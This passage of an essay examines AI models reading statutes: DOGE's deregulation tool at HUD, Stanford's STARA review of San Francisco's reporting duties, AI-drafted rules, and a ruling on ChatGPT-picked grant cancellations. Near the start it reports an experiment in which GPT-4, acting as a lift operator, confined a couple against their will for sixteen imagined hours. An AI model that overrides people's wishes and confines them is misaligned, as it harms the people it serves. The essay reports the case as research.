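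He and colleagues suggest borrowing legal tools for such cases, including a ranking of rules and a canon that gives effect to neither of two provisions if they truly contradict each other and were adopted at the same time. That canon would be a poor choice for many important conflicts. A constitution that dropped both helpfulness and safety would be worse than one that kept either. Applying the canon to the debt limit would abolish the spending, the taxes and the cap together.

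A ranking helps more, but it cannot settle a conflict inside a single rule. He and colleagues illustrate this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which are strictly ranked. The highest law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and that a couple apparently unaware of the lockdown wanted to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the couple inside, on the grounds that confinement would harm them less than the virus. After sixteen imagined hours, with the couple shouting and trying to force the doors, it was still holding them. Both releasing and confining them could break the highest law, so the ranking could not decide between the two.

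Researchers could test how models handle a divided lawmaker by adapting Posner and Saran's design. They could write a fictional law that protects a species and a later appropriation for a dam that would destroy that species. In some versions the appropriation would name the dam, and in others it would provide a lump sum. Some versions would include a committee report stating that the protection law did not apply, and others an express override. A model that followed the majority in *Hill* would change its answer only for the override. A model that followed Powell would also respond to the committee report, and one that favoured the newest law would allow the dam in every version.

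Such a test would also need to let the model decline to choose. Posner and Saran required their models to affirm or reverse, or to pick Kansas or Nebraska. The study by He and colleagues allowed only yes or no, although it let the five judges state their confidence. The people who judged the insurance claims could answer that they couldn't decide, but Purushothama and colleagues asked the models for one of two answers. An agent whose principal has given contradictory orders may be most useful if it reports the contradiction and asks which order to follow, and a test that accepts only two answers can't show whether a model would do that.

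## Government agencies that use AI to read their statutes

In May 2025, officials at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) received spreadsheets listing sections of HUD's regulations, the detailed rules it issues under statutes. For each section, a column headed "Statutorily Required" contained a YES or a NO. An official who agreed with a NO was recommending that HUD abolish the section.

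The spreadsheets were part of a campaign by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created in January 2025 and that Elon Musk led at first.

### The deregulation tool

In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that DOGE had built an AI tool to sort federal regulations by whether the law required them. The Post had obtained a presentation dated 1 July. According to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*, DOGE wanted to review about 200,000 regulations and expected that it could eliminate about 100,000 of them. Its deadline was January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration.

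DOGE reported that the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks and had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Daily Beast was almost certainly wrong to take the HUD figure to mean that DOGE had deleted more than a thousand regulations, because an agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before it can repeal anything. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* describes decisions rather than repeals, and adds that three HUD employees confirmed the tool's recent use.

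HUD staff also saw a pitch for SweetREX, a tool named after Christopher Sweet, an undergraduate on leave from the University of Chicago. It runs mainly on Google's Gemini and recommends whether to keep, delete or partly delete each rule. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* treats SweetREX as the tool in the Post's story, while Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* lists them as two separate tools.

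Democracy Forward, a legal group critical of the administration, obtained the instructions for the spreadsheets, which Langmack (2025) had forwarded to HUD staff. The instructions mention only "the system", so the group had to infer that AI produced the answers. The inference is a good one. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports that SweetREX looked for rules that imposed costs on business, limited innovation or used racial classifications, and all three are among the nine criteria in the instructions.

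Some of the nine criteria are about law. A regulation fails the first if it lacks a clear basis in the best reading of its statute, and the eighth if it restates the statute without adding clarification or detail. To pass both, a regulation must add something to the statute, but only what the statute clearly supports.

Three other criteria have little to do with what Congress enacted. They concern whether a regulation costs private parties more than it seems to benefit the public, holds back innovation or economic development without good reason, or unduly burdens business. These criteria follow an executive order of February 2025, in which Trump told agencies to target regulations that were too expensive or obstructed development (The Habitat Group summarises the order). Several of the tests behind the proposed cuts were therefore based on the president's priorities, even though the column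 heading referred to what Congress had required.

The review process also favoured cutting, which would push the results towards repeal even if the AI made no mistakes. Officials had to treat elimination as "the default case". They had to write three or four sentences to save a section that the system had marked NO, ideally explaining why it was essential, but only about one to cut a section marked YES. An official could have accepted 300 NOs without explanation, but objecting to 100 of them would have required 300 or 400 sentences.

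An employee at an agency that tested DOGE's tool said it had made several errors, which TechSpot describes as misreading the law. One person's account isn't enough to show how often this happened. DOGE's estimates of the time saved also look doubtful. In its pitch to HUD, DOGE claimed that officials took about 36 hours to review more than 100,000 public comments and would take 2.4 hours with SweetREX. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the 36-hour figure was "wildly incorrect", because even hurried reviews often took weeks (FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*).

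It is unclear whether HUD rescinded any rules based on SweetREX's output; one of FedScoop's sources could not tell from the documents or the Federal Register. HUD's public inventory of its AI systems doesn't list the tool, although a 2022 law requires agencies to keep such inventories. In July 2026, six months after DOGE's deadline, the administration published a plan to eliminate 702 rules (Revell (2026), in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*). We can't compare this figure directly with the 100,000 in the presentation, because one repeal can remove many sections, but the administration was clearly far from halving federal regulation.

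### Regulations that no statute requires

Suppose a statute orders a department to set standards for safe rental housing, and the department issues ten, covering smoke alarms, wiring, lead paint and so on. The statute mentions none of these, so a reader who considers any one of them alone could honestly say that the statute doesn't require it. But if the department abolished all ten, it would break the law, because it would have no standards. A reader who concluded that the department could abolish them all because none is individually required would be making the same mistake that MacCallum's assistant made about the ashtrays.

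Even when a department could lawfully drop a whole set of regulations, Congress may want it to keep them. A statute might not mention a regulation for any of several reasons.

| Why the statute doesn't mention the requirement | What this suggests Congress wanted |
|---|---|
| Congress left the details to the agency | Some regulation, with the agency choosing its content |
| Members disagreed and passed the question on | A decision by somebody else |
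| Nobody foresaw the problem | Nothing definite, though the statute's purpose may help |
| Congress considered the requirement and rejected it | No such regulation |

The spreadsheet could show NO in all four cases, but only the last is good evidence that Congress didn't want the regulation.

In May 2026, HUD dropped a rule that required its own officers to sign off on housing projects that had already passed an environmental review. According to The Real Deal (2026), HUD publicly argued that the step duplicated earlier work and that no statute had ever explicitly required it. Duplication is a reason to drop the step, but the statute's silence shows at most that HUD was free to do so. Nothing shows that HUD used AI here, but an AI asked only about the statute would have supplied the argument from silence, which is the weaker of the two.

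HUD has proposed removing its regulations on "disparate impact", which cover housing practices that harm a protected group even if nobody intended to discriminate. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* explains that HUD wants courts, rather than the agency, to work out when the Fair Housing Act covers such cases. HUD does not claim that the Act rules them out. The repeal would therefore be no evidence of whether Congress wanted landlords to be liable.

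A president who campaigned on cutting regulation needs to know which regulations the executive branch can repeal without going back to Congress, and DOGE's question, "does a statute require this?", is a sensible way to find out. Congress often gives agencies choices knowing that different presidents will make them differently. But the answer only shows where the agency has a choice. The agency still has to decide whether a regulation is worth keeping, and the instructions at HUD largely determined that in advance.

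### What Loper Bright asks of an agency

The HUD criteria cite *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2024. In that case, a fisheries agency had required some herring boats to pay for the government observers they carried. The statute allowed the agency to put observers on board but didn't say who should pay in that fishery. Lower courts had upheld the fees because they found the agency's reading reasonable and deferred to it, under the doctrine that Roberts had declined to apply in *King*.

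The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine. It held that judges must use their "independent judgment" to decide whether an agency has acted within its authority. They may not defer to the agency just because the statute is ambiguous, since in the Court's view even an ambiguous statute has a best reading that judges must find.

Before 2024, a model that found one defensible reading of an unclear statute was useful to an agency, since a court would probably accept that reading. Now the reading has to be the one a judge would reach independently. It doesn't help an agency in court to show that its model was confident or gave the same answer a thousand times. Experiments have also shown that a model may settle on one meaning of a vague term without mentioning the others.

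In October 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to treat regulations as unlawful if they didn't rest on a statute's "single, best meaning", according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Trump Regulatory Policy*. But *Loper Bright* applies to repeals too, so if HUD repeals a regulation because it thinks the statute forbids it, a judge will decide independently whether HUD is right. If HUD concedes that the regulation is lawful but considers it bad policy, it must give good reasons for repealing it. The Supreme Court established the requirement to give reasons in 1983, when it rejected the government's attempt to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars.

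The decision also gives less support to mass repeal than the criteria suggest. The Court accepted that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, for example by telling it to regulate as "appropriate", and that judges should then enforce the limits of that discretion and check the agency's reasoning. It said that earlier rulings under the old doctrine still stood, and that an agency's reading deserves respect if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it since. A new reading that a model proposes for a statute from the 1970s therefore carries less weight in court than a reading the agency has held since then.

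The former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the Court had only vaguely described the ways Congress can delegate authority, and that it was "infeasible" for a language model to make reasoned judgments about them. "Infeasible" seems too strong, given how well the newest models handled difficult legal tests in the experiments with judges. The more serious problem is that courts have never ruled on most sections of federal regulation. Nobody has a set of correct answers for 1,083 sections at HUD, so the department can't know how often its tool is right.

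### San Francisco's forgotten reports

Researchers at Stanford University's RegLab used AI for an easier task. Their Statutory Research Assistant, or STARA, searches a legal code for every provision that fits a description. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Software first cuts the code into pieces of about 1,000 words and adds the context needed to understand each one, such as definitions from distant sections or the opening words of a list. The user describes what to look for, and a language model turns the description into a step-by-step test. A keyword search produces a shortlist of several thousand pieces. The model then applies the test to each one and writes an explanation of the result.

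The researchers tested STARA on federal crimes. Justice Department lawyers spent two years in the 1980s trying to count these crimes, then settled for a guess of about 3,000. In the table, precision is the share of a system's results that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct provisions that the system found.

| System | Provisions found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 1,983 | 98% | 99.8% |
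| Gemini Deep Research | 282 | 89% | 14% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 84 | 88% | 4% |
| Westlaw's AI survey tool | 113 | 42% | 7% |

Nobody has a complete list of federal crimes, so the recall figures are based on incomplete lists. In a separate comparison, Surani and colleagues found that a language model with simple instructions had a precision of 58 per cent, which rose to 96 per cent with better instructions and basic context.

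*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reported a harder test, with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about the states' unemployment insurance laws. The answers came from a survey that Labor Department lawyers spend more than six months compiling. STARA was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a tool from LexisNexis and 58 per cent for one from Westlaw. Many of STARA's apparent errors turned out to be the lawyers' omissions, and correcting these raised its score to 92 per cent. The researchers, some of whom had helped to build STARA, concentrated these corrections on its results, so comparing the 92 per cent with the other tools' scores would be unfair.

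Even this kind of search involves some interpretation. One question was whether a state lets unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business. The Labor Department listed ten states. STARA found nine of those and five others, including Minnesota, which has no programme of that name but has one that Afane and colleagues considered "functionally equivalent". A strict reader might leave Minnesota out. If HUD's tool had matched the 8 per cent error rate on its harder question, it would still have been wrong about some 87 of the 1,083 sections.

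In San Francisco, the City Attorney's Office used STARA to search about 16 million words of city laws and resolutions for every report that officials are required to write. The number of required reports had more than doubled since 2000, and the search found 528. According to Apolitical, the city could change 488 of these by ordinary legislation. Lawyers checked each result, and the office then asked the departments which reports were still useful. In June 2025 it proposed to abolish 140 of the 488, lighten 34 and leave the other 314 unchanged.

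Some of the 140 were easy cases. Public works officials still had to report every two years on newspaper racks that the city had removed, and an 80-year-old provision demanded quarterly reports from an agency that closed in 2012. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) quotes City Attorney David Chiu, who thought his office would probably never have attempted the project without STARA because the code is so long. The project is the best evidence for defenders of such tools. A legislature can't decide whether it still wants a duty it has forgotten, and STARA applied one definition to the whole code at almost no cost. A related search for the city's boards and commissions took 20 minutes and cost 86 cents, compared with an estimated $3,000 by hand. It found 33 missing from the existing list.

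AI saved time only on the search. Checking the results, consulting the departments and writing the proposal took about as long as they would have without it. DOGE had promised to cut rulemaking time by at least 90 per cent. San Francisco's experience suggests that an agency could save that much only by skipping most of the work that follows the search.

What the city asked STARA also affected the outcome, though less directly than at HUD. The city asked for a list of reports rather than a list of subjects on which the supervisors lacked information, so the project was likely to end with fewer reports. Reports are one of the main ways a legislature monitors its agents, and the departments that owed these reports helped decide which ones to abolish. They knew best which reports were a waste of time, but they also stood to gain from less scrutiny, much as TVA stood to gain from what it told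 Congress about the snail darter.

The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, had to make the final decision and was due to vote on 30 June 2026. Several supervisors and the board's clerk objected that the proposal was too broad to follow. Supervisor Myrna Melgar had herself used an AI, Anthropic's Claude, to understand what it would change. During a two-week delay, amendments restored reports on sexual harassment and small businesses, and a requirement that the police and the district attorney share data on domestic violence. The board then passed the 362-page ordinance by seven votes to four (Mission Local (2026)).

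The amendments show that the board still wanted some of the reports that lawyers and departments had marked for removal. The ordinance also changed the city's audits of its use of surveillance technology from every year to every five years, and Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that this would weaken civil liberties. Melgar agreed with the substance of the ordinance but voted against it because she thought removing reports involved "policy decisions" that deserved a fuller process. An AI that later tried to learn the board's wishes from this ordinance should give little weight to any single page of it.

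Congress may have a similar problem on a larger scale. STARA found more than 11,000 reporting duties in federal statutes, thousands of them missing from the House clerk's official list. Surani and colleagues also found that agencies never file most of the reports they are legally required to make public, which they see as a promising area for reform. The text of the law can't show whether nobody misses these reports or whether Congress wanted them and the agencies disobeyed. If the agencies disobeyed, repealing the requirements would reward them for it.

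The Stanford team has since applied its methods to 500 million words of state statutes. According to Stanford HAI, New York Governor Kathy Hochul relied on this work when she ordered state agencies to remove outdated requirements. The agencies can repeal their own regulations, but they need the legislature's agreement to remove a duty that comes from a statute.

### Draft rules in twenty minutes

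Officials at the Department of Transportation want AI to write new rules as well as review old ones. ProPublica obtained notes of a meeting at which Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule from Gemini. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, a process that can now take months or years. "We want good enough," he said. According to an employee, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule but had not yet published it.

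In a December 2025 demonstration for staff of a rule-writing department, the presenter typed in a few keywords and Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation itself. The presenter reportedly called most of the explanatory material in such documents "word salad". But agencies use that material to set out their legal authority, their evidence and their answers to objections, and a court reviewing the rule will look there for the agency's reasons.

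Zerzan focused on speed and volume, with little attention to what Congress wanted, and told colleagues that Trump was "very excited" about the plan. A model that starts from keywords has to guess the statute's purpose unless someone gives it the statute and asks about that purpose. Staff could do that and then correct the draft, as the presenter expected, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, told ProPublica that agencies should try these tools, but with a lot of scepticism.

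The plan may also be less of a breakthrough than it sounds, since two of the administration's top technology officials doubted Zerzan's claim that the department was leading the way, and one of them attributed it to marketing. By August 2026, the department's published AI plans included a tool to sort public comments and detect their sentiment (SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026)). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral. Such counts save time, but one letter that points out a conflict with the statute can matter more than 10,000 expressions of support, and a tally of opinions would hide it. The Treasury has gone further and reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents (*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities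 and Federal Rulemaking* (2026)).

### Who answers for the model's answer

A federal court has ruled on one of DOGE's uses of AI, though the case involved grants, not regulations. In 2025 DOGE officials used ChatGPT to help pick out National Endowment for the Humanities grants that they associated with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The government then cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. ChatGPT's selections included a grant for an anthology of short stories about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

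On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful because the endowment's statute did not authorise them and they ran contrary to Congress's purpose in creating the endowment (Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026)). She also found that they violated the Constitution's guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The Miami Herald reported that she criticised the instructions officials had given ChatGPT as ill-defined and lacking context. Officials had asked whether a project was related to DEI, but the statute was about supporting the humanities, so they could not have learned what Congress wanted even from a perfect answer.

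The government argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument" (PBS). On that reasoning, an agency that adopts a model's reading of a statute is responsible for it as if one of its own lawyers had written it.

Critics of AI in rulemaking doubt that courts will be able to check the work as easily next time. The Center for Progressive Reform points out that an agency may not base a rule on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. If a model relies on such a factor, the agency has in effect done so too, and may never find out. This worry is fair for a model that recommends thousands of repeals, but it applies less to STARA, because a lawyer can look up each provision and see whether it requires a report.

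The campaign group Public Citizen opposes the use of AI at every stage of rulemaking. In its memo *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry argues that checking a model's work properly would probably take longer than having experts do the work themselves. San Francisco's use of AI is a counterexample, at least for searches. Skerry's more useful point is that a court could require an agency to explain how it prompted its model and how staff checked the answers.

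Agencies may resist disclosing their prompts. HUD has refused public records requests for AI prompts, arguing that they are part of its private deliberations (Freedom of the Press Foundation). The law protects such deliberations so that officials can advise one another frankly. But HUD's instructions contained the default of elimination, the unequal burden of explanation and the tests of cost and innovation, and outsiders know this only because HUD released that document in full. Without such a document, someone challenging a repeal might see a NO in the "Statutorily Required" column and be unable to tell what question it answered.
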